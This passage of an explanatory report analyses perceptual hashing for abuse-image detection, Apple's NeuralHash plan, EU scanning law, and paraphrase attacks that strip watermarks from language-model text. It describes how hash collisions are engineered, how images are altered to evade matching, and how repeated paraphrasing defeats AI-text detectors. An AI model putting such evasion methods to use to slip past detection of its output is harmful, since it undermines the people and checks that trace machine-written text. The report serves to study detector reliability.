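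The estimate of 34.2 bits depends on a single false match. When a test produces one rare event, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the share for 100 million pictures could be anywhere from 0.01% to 3%. The 32 false matches at a threshold of 175 give a firmer estimate.

A more basic uncertainty is whether celebrities' faces are a good substitute for the pictures that platforms check. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel chose faces because abuse images often contain them and people keep many photographs of faces on their phones. They asked organisations that hold abuse images to help with a test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper. They acknowledge that their collection is mostly celebrities facing the camera, that more than 70% of the celebrities are white, and that real abuse images vary more. Error rates on real material may therefore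 be somewhat lower. They call the collection a starting point and doubt that the difference could account for a gap of several orders of magnitude.

### What "one in 50 billion" counts

The figure of one in 50 billion began as a design requirement. In written testimony to the US Congress in 2019, Farid gave it as an estimate of PhotoDNA's actual performance, without explaining how it was measured. The European Commission repeated it in 2023 as a result "based on testing", and its 2025 report again says the rate is that low for some tools.

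Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA fails the requirement of one false match in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. But they compare that figure with the share of pictures in a pool that match any other picture in it, which grows with the size of the pool. Per compared pair, their result at a threshold of 150 is about one in 20 billion, or two and a half times the required rate. That difference could easily be chance, because a test of 19.6 billion pairs would produce at least one false match about a third of the time even if the true rate were one in 50 billion. At a threshold of 175, the measured rate is about 80 times too high, which chance can't explain.

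The requirement itself refers to misclassifying an image, which suggests a rate per image checked. A platform compares each upload with every hash on its list, so the risk for an innocent picture grows with the length of the list. If the uploads and the listed pictures resembled one another as much as the celebrity faces do, the chances would be roughly these:

| Hashes on the list | Chance of a false match at threshold 150 | At threshold 175 |
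|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 600 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 600,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 600 |

To have a false-match rate of one in 50 billion per image against a list of a million hashes, a hash function would need an effective length of about 55 bits on the pictures it checks. PhotoDNA's effective length for faces is far shorter.

Real traffic probably produces false matches at a lower rate than the last row shows. At one false match in 20,000, Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would have produced nearly half a million false matches in 2024, but the company identified only about 26,000 items as abuse material. Reviewers may have discarded some false matches before Microsoft counted, and nobody outside the company knows the size of its list. More likely, most uploads are not close-up faces, and pictures without people seldom match anything by accident.

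A rate of one in 50 billion per image would also be very hard to confirm. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would need to scan about 150 billion innocent images without a false match, which would take more than 15 years at Microsoft's 2024 volume. Someone would have to check every match by hand. A rate per pair is much easier to test, because about 550,000 different pictures contain 150 billion pairs. The claim may therefore have been fair for pairs of varied pictures at a strict threshold, but no published test supports it for images checked against a long list.

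### How strong black-box attacks are

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the hash function's inner workings. Contrary to most earlier studies, they found that all three resisted these attacks under realistic limits on image distortion and the number of queries. An attack that spoils the picture or needs millions of queries may be of little practical use.

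That finding is compatible with the success of Deryck and colleagues, because they knew the formula. The two results suggest that secrecy did protect PhotoDNA, but less after the 2021 leak and much less after the 2026 description. A limit on queries is realistic when an attacker has to send every picture to a platform that may notice, but it doesn't apply to someone with a private copy of the function.

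Madden and colleagues were also less reassuring about privacy. A later version of their work, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), introduces a way to reconstruct pictures from hashes with less training data, as well as a black-box attack that needs fewer queries. They argue that companies often deploy perceptual hashes hastily, without enough security testing.

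*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, 2026) has since used a language model to write attack programs and repeatedly improve the ones that worked best. Of the hashes tested, the method gained least on PhotoDNA. This agrees with the finding that PhotoDNA is fairly resistant to black-box attacks, although a small gain could also mean that earlier attacks had left little room for improvement. Either way, an attacker who can use the published formula has little need for a better search method.

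### Human review and appeals

If a person checks each matched picture before anyone is accused, innocent photographs should be cleared, whether they matched by chance or someone engineered the match. Prokos and colleagues consider this human review the main reason that false matches have done limited damage on ordinary platforms, where the company can already see what its users upload. *Media Integrity and Authentication* also recommends human checks against collisions.

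The companies' own figures suggest that most matches are correct. According to the European Commission, Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged under the EU rules in 2024, or 0.54%. In 2023, they rejected 18 of 1,576, or 1.14%. These are shares of flagged items, so they can't be compared with a rate of one in 50 billion images.

Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) covers private messages on Messenger and Instagram that involved a user in the EU and were not end-to-end encrypted. In 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million pictures and videos that its matching system had identified. Users appealed about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, which it reports as an overturn rate of 0.12%.

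The 0.12% is the number of items Meta restored divided by the number it acted on. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat it as a false positive rate and say it is in line with their own estimates. But those estimates measure the share of pictures in a pool that match another, so the two numbers could agree only by coincidence. Meta's figure also covers its whole matching system, so it doesn't measure PhotoDNA's performance alone.

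The 0.12% figure probably understates the rate of wrong matches. Users appealed only 5% of the decisions, and some innocent users may have been afraid to appeal or may have given up on the account. Meta checks daily samples of the matches and any large clusters, but does not say that a person looks at every item. However, only 2.3% of the appeals succeeded, compared with 67% of disputes over Content ID claims. Unless Meta rejects good appeals far more often than YouTube's claimants do, this suggests that its matching is much more accurate than Content ID's, or at least that its rule about what is forbidden is much clearer.

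During review, employees look at private pictures, some of them innocent, and the company stores wrongly flagged material while it decides. An appeal can take a long time, and the user may have no access to the account or its data until it ends. Prokos and colleagues add that companies often keep a user's account closed even after the police find that the report was wrong.

Human review also can't correct a missed match, because nobody looks at a picture the system didn't flag. Review makes it safer to use a loose threshold, which misses fewer copies, but it doesn't help when someone has altered a picture enough to escape that threshold. A reviewer can usually see at a glance that a flagged holiday photograph is not an abuse image, but a teacher who rereads an essay flagged by a text detector may find nothing in it that shows who wrote it.

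Governments have kept the system despite the attacks because its benefits are large enough. The Commission's report says voluntary detection has helped identify thousands of children and has removed millions of images and videos from circulation, although it calls the data incomplete. An exemption from EU privacy rules now lets companies scan private messages until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

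With end-to-end encryption, a company can't read its users' messages, so a reviewer can see a picture only if a match unlocks it. A false match then exposes a private photograph before anyone has established that the match was false, and an attacker who can engineer matches can choose whose photographs the company sees. Prokos and colleagues argue that a perceptual hash used this way becomes part of the encryption and has to meet a much higher standard of security than its designers intended.

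## NeuralHash: Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In early August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage service. At the time Apple held the encryption keys to those photos and could have scanned them on its servers, as other companies did with photos their users uploaded. Its design moved part of the checking to the phone so that Apple would learn nothing about an account's photos until many of them had matched known CSAM.

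### How the system would have worked

The phone would first compute a perceptual hash, called NeuralHash, of each photograph. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) extracted a copy of the program from a Mac and describe how it works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The program resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it through a neural network, which converts it into 128 numbers. The network was trained to produce similar numbers for altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar numbers for different pictures.

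The 128 numbers can be treated as the position of a point in a space of 128 dimensions. A fixed table defines 96 planes that cut through this space, and each plane supplies one bit of the hash:

bit *i* = 1 if **b**ᵢ · **z** > 0, and 0 otherwise

**z** is the picture's row of numbers and **b**ᵢ describes the *i*-th plane. The *i*-th bit records which side of that plane **z** is on. A slight edit usually moves **z** too little to cross any plane, so the hash stays the same.

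Caudill (2021) points out that NeuralHash, unlike PhotoDNA, was meant to give an altered copy an identical hash rather than a similar one. That made the cryptography simpler, because testing whether two hidden hashes are equal is easier than measuring the distance between them. It also meant that a single changed bit in the hash would cause a miss.

Apple's plan used a form of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) explains that in Apple's version even the shared items stay hidden until their number exceeds a threshold. Each phone would carry a list of hashes from NCMEC and other child-protection organisations. Apple blinded the list with a secret key so that nobody could read it from the phone. For every photo,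 the phone would upload an encrypted "voucher" containing the comparison result and a reduced copy of the photo. The phone's owner could not tell whether anything had matched.

Each matching voucher would give Apple one share of a key to the account's vouchers. The shares work like points on a curve. It takes two points to determine a straight line, because countless lines pass through any single point. A more complicated curve can take 30 points to determine, and someone with 29 of them still knows nothing about the key. With enough matches, Apple could decrypt only the reduced copies of the matching pictures. Its servers would check these copies with a second perceptual hash, and an employee would look at any that still matched before Apple reported anyone.

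### The threshold of 30 matches

In a document released on 13 August and summarised in MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), Apple said it expected to start with a threshold of 30 pictures. It also claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. According to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple said it might change the threshold after more testing but would always keep it high enough to meet that rate.

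Requiring many matches is a powerful protection if false matches are independent of one another. Suppose that one innocent photograph in a million matches something on the list, and that an account holds 100,000 photographs. The expected number of false matches, λ, is 0.1. If one match were enough, about 10% of such accounts would be flagged wrongly. For 30 matches the calculation is

chance of 30 or more ≈ λ³⁰ e^(−λ) / 30! ≈ 3 / 10⁶³

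To reach one chance in a trillion at this error rate, an account would need nearly six million photographs.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that false matches are independent. People take several shots of the same scene, and a perceptual hash is designed to give near-identical pictures the same code. If the 100,000 photographs consisted of 3,333 sets of 30 near-identical shots, a single set that matched by mistake would cause a false flag, and the chance of that would be about one in 300. No real library is like that, but the example shows how much the result depends on independence, even if the hash's average error rate stays the same. The natural collisions among faces are a reason to doubt that false matches are independent. Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit organisation, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the 100.5 million photographs in Apple's main test, and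 that the hash might not treat all kinds of images alike.

The threshold also had a cost. Someone who kept 20 known abuse images in iCloud would never have been reported.

A university could use the same idea by investigating only students whose work a detector flags repeatedly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and the university investigates any student with at least three flags in ten essays. If the errors are independent, it would investigate about one honest student in 9,000. Repeated flags are much weaker evidence when they have a common cause, such as a student's writing style. The false flags might all fall on 5% of honest students, whose style sets off the detector a fifth of the time. About a third of those students would reach three flags, which is one honest student in 62 overall.

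### The first engineered collision

The week after Apple published its threshold, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that a version of NeuralHash was already in Apple's software. Ygvar had worked out how to extract it and convert it to a common format. Cory Cornelius soon used the converted version to create two dissimilar pictures with the same hash.

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) reports that Apple called the model's accessibility "expected behavior". By then, Apple had also said that it chose the second hash to reject innocent pictures that someone had altered to match the list. Eric Rescorla, an internet-security specialist, quotes the passage on his blog, Educated Guesswork.

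Rescorla thought the collision changed little. In *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, published on Educated Guesswork, he distinguishes forgery (here, giving an innocent picture the hash of a listed one) from evasion. Both require knowledge of the hash function, which he had assumed attackers would get. He was surprised only that a version was already on people's devices.

A forger faced three further obstacles. The list was blinded, so the forger would not know which hashes to aim for. The altered picture would also have to match under the second hash and then deceive a human reviewer. Rescorla saw weaknesses in all three. Anyone who had a listed image could compute its NeuralHash, so some entries were bound to leak. The second hash would help only if few of the pictures that collided under NeuralHash also collided under it, and he wanted Apple to publish figures on the overlap.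 Human review would work poorly if reviewers had a great many pictures to check.

His argument against forgery is fairly convincing. An attacker would have to get about 30 altered pictures into the victim's photo library, and could not test them against the second hash because Apple kept it on its servers. Keeping a hash secret is not complete protection, since Saadatpanah and colleagues evaded Content ID without a copy of the system. But even a successful forgery would probably only invade the victim's privacy and waste some of a reviewer's time, since the reviewer would see harmless pictures.

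Rescorla conceded that Apple had no clear countermeasure to evasion, but he thought this mattered little because anyone who feared detection could turn off iCloud Photos. That is a good defence of Apple's plan, but it is weak for client-side scanning in general. If a law required messaging apps to scan every picture, users could not opt out, and evading the hash would become the obvious thing to try.

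Ygvar had also noticed that rounding differences between processors could change a few bits of the hash from one device to another. Rescorla wrote that because the system needed exact matches, Apple would have to make the results consistent or put every possible version of each hash on the list.

### What attackers could do with the hash function

Struppek and colleagues tested forgery on a larger scale. They made a stand-in list from 20,580 photographs of dogs instead of abuse images. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 other photographs until its NeuralHash was identical to one on the list, and succeeded with 90.81%. The altered pictures averaged 0.96 against the originals on a standard scale of visual similarity, where 1 means no difference.

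In this white-box attack, the researchers could read the whole list of hashes and aimed each photograph at whichever one was already closest. A real forger would lack that advantage, because Apple's list was blinded and he would know only the hashes of images he possessed. The experiment shows that NeuralHash itself offers little resistance, but it did not test the checks that follow it.

The researchers could also change a picture's hash so that it no longer matched, in some cases using only standard image edits. They found that a hash reveals some information about the picture's content, as Athalye had found for PhotoDNA. They concluded that hashes of this type were not ready for client-side scanning.

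Jain and colleagues focused on evasion, and their attack did not require knowing how a hash function worked. They tested five widely used functions (aHash, dHash, Facebook's PDQ and two versions of pHash) but not NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. For every function, they could alter more than 99.9% of images so that they escaped detection while still showing the same thing. Because the alterations varied a great deal, an operator that added the altered copies it found to the list, as Facebook did with the Christchurch video, would not catch the rest.

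Madden and colleagues later reached almost the opposite conclusion about black-box attacks, although both studies included PDQ. Much of the disagreement is probably because Madden and colleagues limited the attacker's queries. Jain and colleagues set no limit, because in client-side scanning the hash function runs on the attacker's own phone. Their attacker also knew the matching threshold. The provider of a text watermark has to weigh a similar risk when deciding whether to let the public use its detector.

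An operator could loosen the matching threshold so that an attacker has to spoil the picture to escape detection. Jain and colleagues calculated that thresholds large enough to make their attack harder would probably cause the system to flag and decrypt more than a billion images a day. At ten seconds per image, reviewing a billion images a day would take about 350,000 people working eight hours each.

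Apple's 30-match threshold would not solve this problem. Jain and colleagues estimate that more than two billion people use encrypted messaging. With a billion false matches a day, each person would get one every two days on average, and the typical user would reach 30 in about two months. Requiring many matches greatly reduces false flags when the error rate is low, but only delays them when it is high.

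### Three different objections

Public criticism often ran together three objections that have different answers.

One objection to Apple's plan was that people could fool the hash. That is equally true of PhotoDNA on a company's server, and better engineering can reduce the harm. Apple's second hash and its reviewers were reasonable protection against false accusations, but not against evasion.

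Another objection, specific to client-side scanning, was that Apple would be handing its detector to the people it wanted to detect. Apple could have hidden the hash function more carefully, but Rescorla noted that this would have undercut its promise that outsiders could verify the system. Only the parts on Apple's servers could stay secret without breaking that promise.

The third objection was that Apple, or a government with power over it, could widen the list. A hash function works in the same way on an abuse image, a banned cartoon and a photograph of a protest. This objection would apply even to a perfect hash, and a more accurate hash would make censorship more effective. Abelson and colleagues argued that governments would press for wider use once the system existed. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* set out the case that Apple was building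 a framework for mass surveillance, and more than 90 organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan.

Apple promised to refuse such demands and to list only hashes supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries. Both safeguards were policies. The list was blinded, which made forgery harder but also meant that phone owners could not read it to check what Apple was looking for.

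Struppek and colleagues described how the hash's weakness could make censorship easier. Without adding anything to the list, an authority could alter a political picture to match an existing entry, spread it among a movement's supporters, and use the matches to identify them. Apple's reviewers would have been an obstacle, since they would have seen a political picture, but they would not protect anyone if the authority itself received the matches.

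### Why Apple withdrew the plan

Apple postponed the system in early September 2021, about a month after announcing it, and said it had listened to customers, advocacy groups and researchers. It dropped the plan in December 2022 and announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos the same day.

Apple explained more fully why it had dropped the plan in August 2023, when Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, answered a letter from the Heat Initiative, a campaign group. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and demands to search for other types. He also mentioned innocent parents whom other platforms had accused over pictures of their babies. Those cases are weak evidence against NeuralHash, because matching photos against a list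 of known images is not designed to judge new family photos.

By Apple's own account, the danger of wider surveillance weighed heavily in its decision, as did the security of stored data. That account is not conclusive, since a company may prefer to attribute a retreat to principle rather than to flaws in its product, but the order of events supports it. MacRumors was already reporting fears of government abuse on 13 August, before Ygvar extracted the model. The collision came about two weeks before the postponement and may have made the plan harder to defend, but there is no public evidence that it was decisive.

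### The law in December 2026

Governments kept debating client-side scanning after Apple dropped its plan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that would have extended this scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament rejected that part, and so did the member states after years of negotiation.

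The EU has meanwhile relied on a temporary exemption from its privacy rules that lets companies choose to scan unencrypted messages. In March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed on 3 April. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*). The EU restored the exemption in July. It still doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

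The European Parliament and Council of the EU's new law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), describes a hash as a "unique, non-reconvertible digital signature". Neither adjective fits a perceptual hash, given the natural collisions and Athalye's reconstructions. More usefully, the law calls for companies to publish the number and proportion of false positives for each technology they use. Missed images are harder to count, so the reports will probably contain little about evasion.

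Negotiations over the permanent regulation continue after a sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private messages. Parliament wants searches only of specific users, with a judge's approval, and only for known material. The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine of them also want it to cover new images and grooming. Matching against a list cannot find either, so companies would have to use classifiers.

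Until late November, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. A proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council, leaked on 1 December, would remove that explicit protection (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators hope to finish on 8 December, but a deal is far from certain.

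By the day of the leak, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) quotes them describing perceptual hashing as "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". The published attacks support their claim about security. Their warning about error rates of a few per cent applies better to classifiers than to hash matching, which at ordinary thresholds wrongly matches a far smaller share of images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation, says that matching known images is effective and protects privacy.

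In the UK, section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages, or to try to develop such technology. The Act has no exemption for end-to-end encryption, although ministers told Parliament before it passed that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible. Accredited technology must meet government-approved minimum standards of accuracy. How testers measure accuracy matters, because a test on ordinary copies would not reveal the weakness that Jain and colleagues found by deliberately altering images.

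## The 2023 paraphrase attacks on text detection

In January 2023, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a practical way to watermark a language model's output. By the end of March, two other groups had used paraphrasing models to reword watermarked text until the detector missed much of it. The experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, so the percentages don't describe current products. The attacks still show how rewording makes a text detector fail, and they started an argument about whether any detector can withstand it.

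### The green-list watermark

To pick the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermarking program uses the preceding token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. Before the conversion, the program adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, a green token becomes about seven times as likely as a red token that started with the same logit.

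A simpler version of the watermark forbids red tokens altogether. If "Obama" were on the red list after "Barack", the model could never write the name. Adding a fixed amount to the green tokens' scores instead avoids this, because a token that is almost certain still has the highest score even when it is red.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the split at each position from the preceding token and counts the green tokens. Suppose that *G* of *T* tokens are green and that the green list makes up a share γ of the vocabulary. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about γ*T* green tokens, and the detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that number:

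z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

One published example has 36 tokens and a green share of 0.25, so the expected number of green tokens is 9, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The passage contains 28, which gives z = 19 / 2.6, or about 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the normal curve to estimate the probability of this result by chance at 6 in 100 trillion. The normal curve is inaccurate for extreme counts in so short a text. The exact binomial probability is about one in 20 billion, which is still convincing.

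With a threshold of z = 4, the detector should wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. It found the watermark in 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small model. Most misses were passages where the model had few plausible next tokens, often because it was reproducing memorised text. Repetition can cause false positives in human writing, because a phrase whose second word is green adds to the score each time it appears. The researchers therefore recommend counting each pair of tokens only once.

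### Why one changed word can spoil two counts

Suppose a watermarked text contains the words "voted to close the library" and an editor replaces "close" with "shut". The detector now looks up "shut" in the list seeded by "to", where it may be green or red. It also looks up "the" in the list seeded by "shut" instead of "close", so the colour of "the" is now a matter of chance too, even though the editor didn't change that word.

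If someone who doesn't know the key replaces a random fraction *f* of the tokens, a position keeps its bias towards green only if both its own token and the preceding one survive. The probability of that is (1 − *f*)², so

z after editing ≈ (1 − *f*)² × z before editing

In one test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with a green share of one half, 200-token passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives z = 8.4. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random would reduce this to about 4.1, barely above the threshold. A longer text remains detectable after more editing. A 1,000-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens starts at z = 18.8, and an editor would have to replace about 54% of it to lower the score to the threshold.

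Some versions of the watermark seed each split with several preceding tokens, which makes the lists harder for outsiders to work out but can also make the watermark more fragile. If the seed depends on all of the last four tokens, one replacement can disturb five counts, and the same 30% rate of random edits would reduce z from 8.4 to about 1.4.

An attacker who knows the lists can weaken the watermark more with each edit by choosing words that make both positions red. Even so, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that changing 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text made only of green tokens would leave 600 green, for a z of 6.3. They estimated that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens. Changing that many by hand would be a lot of work, but a paraphrasing model can change far more in seconds.

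### DIPPER

Krishna and colleagues built such a model, called DIPPER, with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on pairs of passages from different English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translations of the same paragraph are natural paraphrases of each other. They shuffled the sentences in one passage of each pair so that DIPPER would also learn to reorder text. Users can set how much it rewords and how much it reorders.

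The paraphraser can't apply the same watermark as the model that wrote the text, because the paraphrase would then contain a fresh watermark.

The table shows detection rates for 300-token passages that GPT-2 XL wrote to continue two-sentence extracts from Wikipedia articles. The false positive rate is 1% throughout. The last column gives the share of paraphrases that scored at least as high as an average human paraphrase on an automatic measure of closeness in meaning to the original.

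| Rewriting by DIPPER | Watermark | DetectGPT | OpenAI's classifier | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70.3% | 21.6% | – |
| Light rewording | 97.1% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 99.2% |
| Moderate rewording | 85.8% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 98.4% |
| Heavy rewording | 68.9% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 96.9% |
| Heavy rewording and reordering | 57.2% | 4.6% | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Light rewording was enough to defeat DetectGPT in most cases, while the watermark weakened gradually. DetectGPT flags text that is more probable than its close variants, and text no longer has this property once DIPPER has reworded it. The watermark consists of many small pieces of evidence, and a paraphrase removes only some of them.

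DetectGPT was also unreliable before anyone attacked it. It detected only 14.3% of unaltered passages from OPT-13B, a larger model, and none from GPT-3.5 at the same false positive rate. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. These results are therefore weak evidence about current classifiers, which are much more accurate on unaltered text.

### Storing every output

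Krishna and colleagues proposed the store of past outputs, the closest thing text has to a hash list, as a defence against their own attack. In a test with 3,000 stored answers to questions, it detected 97.8% of DIPPER's heaviest paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's answers, compared with 55.8% for the watermark. This result used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Vectors that represent meaning detected 87.7%. The difference grew when the store contained answers from three models to the same questions, with BM25 detecting 95.2% and the vectors 75.4%.

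Searching by words worked better than the proposed method of searching by meaning. The likely reason is that a paraphrase keeps names and technical terms, which few unrelated texts share, while several answers to one question mean much the same thing. The vectors used to search by meaning therefore had the same trouble with similar answers that NeuralHash had with similar faces.

Detection was poor for short texts. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 words to search for, and its performance levelled off at around 50 words.

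Storage would be cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about five terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk, and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. False matches are a more serious problem as the store grows. The largest store they tested held 15 million outputs, which a provider that answers millions of requests a day would exceed within days or weeks. Growing the store from one million to 15 million outputs lowered the detection rate for paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text by almost ten percentage points. If the rate fell another ten points with every further fifteenfold increase, a store of about three billion outputs would detect roughly 60% of these paraphrases.

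Privacy is a bigger problem for the store than for a hash list. A hash list covers only items someone has judged unwanted or protected, whereas the store covers everything anyone has asked the model to write, including private letters and medical questions. An organisation can share hashes without sharing the pictures, but a BM25 search needs the actual words. Even a checker that answers only yes or no could leak information, because a stranger could submit guesses about what someone else had generated. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

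Only the provider can build the store, since nobody else sees all the outputs. NCMEC can give its hashes to any platform that wants to check uploads, but a teacher would have to submit an essay to every provider. The method doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers, because there is no central record of what those models write.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Krishna and colleagues reworded each text once. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, fed each paraphrase back into the paraphraser up to five times. They used passages of about 300 tokens that continued news articles, and reworded them with DIPPER or a version of Meta's Llama 2.

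At a false positive rate of 1%, one round of paraphrasing reduced detection of the green-list watermark in OPT-13B's text from 99.8% to 80.7% with DIPPER and to 54.6% with Llama 2. Two rounds brought detection below 50% in every setting. The researchers highlight a result in which repeated paraphrasing cut detection from 99.3% to 9.7%. Detection fell further when the attacker could also query the detector and keep the lowest-scoring version, reaching 4.0% for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

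Human raters scored each paraphrase from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the content and for grammar and general quality. The table gives the share of paraphrases that received a 4 or 5.

| Paraphraser | Content, round 1 | Content, round 5 | Quality, round 1 | Quality, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 70.2% | 61.4% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 | 91.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 83.3% |

The text stayed readable, but its meaning sometimes changed. After five rounds with DIPPER, nearly four in ten paraphrases scored 3 or less for content. If accuracy and evasion are independent, only about half of the attempts would both evade detection and preserve the content well. A spammer can accept that success rate, and a student can read the result and correct it. The paraphrases did better in an automatic test, where a question-answering model answered 97% of questions correctly from the original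 passages and 95.5% from the fifth-round DIPPER versions.

Checking text against the store of past outputs detected almost all passages that had been paraphrased once, but no more than about 60% of those paraphrased five times. Small changes in wording and content accumulate until the text is no longer close to the stored original.

Sadasivan and colleagues also made the detector flag human writing. They asked the model to paraphrase a person's text, which automatically added the paraphrase to the store, and the detector then matched the original to it every time. Their example is a teacher who wants to accuse an innocent student, but a student could also cause a false match by accident, by asking a chatbot to polish an essay and then submitting the unpolished draft.

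### How much text a surviving trace needs

In June 2023, the watermark's designers replied in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al.) that paraphrasing dilutes a watermark without removing it. A paraphrase nearly always retains some phrases or long words from the original, and each keeps a little of the bias toward green tokens. Even a slight excess of green tokens becomes statistically significant if the text is long enough.

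Suppose that the proportion of green tokens exceeds the chance level by a fraction ε, so that *G* = γ*T*(1 + ε). Putting this into the formula for z and solving for *T* gives the length at which the detector should reach its threshold:

*T* = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this becomes 48/ε²:

| Green tokens above chance | Tokens needed | Approximate words |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 140 |
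| 20% | 1,200 | 900 |
| 10% | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| 5% | 19,200 | 14,400 |

Halving the excess quadruples the length of text required. Single paraphrases of typical essays probably fall in the upper half of the table. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested human paraphrasing by asking 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length the same, with prizes for the best results. The students removed more of the watermark than DIPPER or GPT-3.5 did, but the detector still found it after an average of about 800 tokens, or some 600 words, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

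This reply doesn't refute the results on repeated paraphrasing. Sadasivan and colleagues used 300-token passages and up to five rounds of paraphrasing, while the reply's main experiments used longer texts and one round. If five rounds leave an excess of only 5%, the detector would need a text as long as a short book. Paraphrasers also tend to shorten text, which removes evidence in addition to weakening it. GPT-3.5, for example, cut 600-token passages to about 300. The average of 800 tokens is also longer than most reviews, emails and social media posts.

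The watermark had an advantage over the store when someone pasted machine-written passages into a longer human text. The store compares whole texts, so the match weakens as the amount of surrounding text grows. A watermark detector can search for the stretch with the highest z-score. For fully paraphrased texts, the store did as well as the watermark or better.

Watermarks may be weaker in text from chat models, because these models often have fewer wordings to choose from than older models, which only continued a passage. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, tested a different watermark on both kinds. In text from the older kind, they could detect it from 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of the text. In unaltered answers from a model trained to follow instructions, typically around 100 tokens long, they detected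 it only about a quarter of the time.

### A limit for any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that better detectors could not solve the problem, because language models are learning to write like people. Their proof uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if the sources never produce the same text. If 60% of machine texts but only 40% of human texts have some feature, and no other feature separates them better, TV is 0.2.

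A detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and at a useful false positive rate such as 1%, it could detect at most 21% of machine texts. Detecting 90% of them at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

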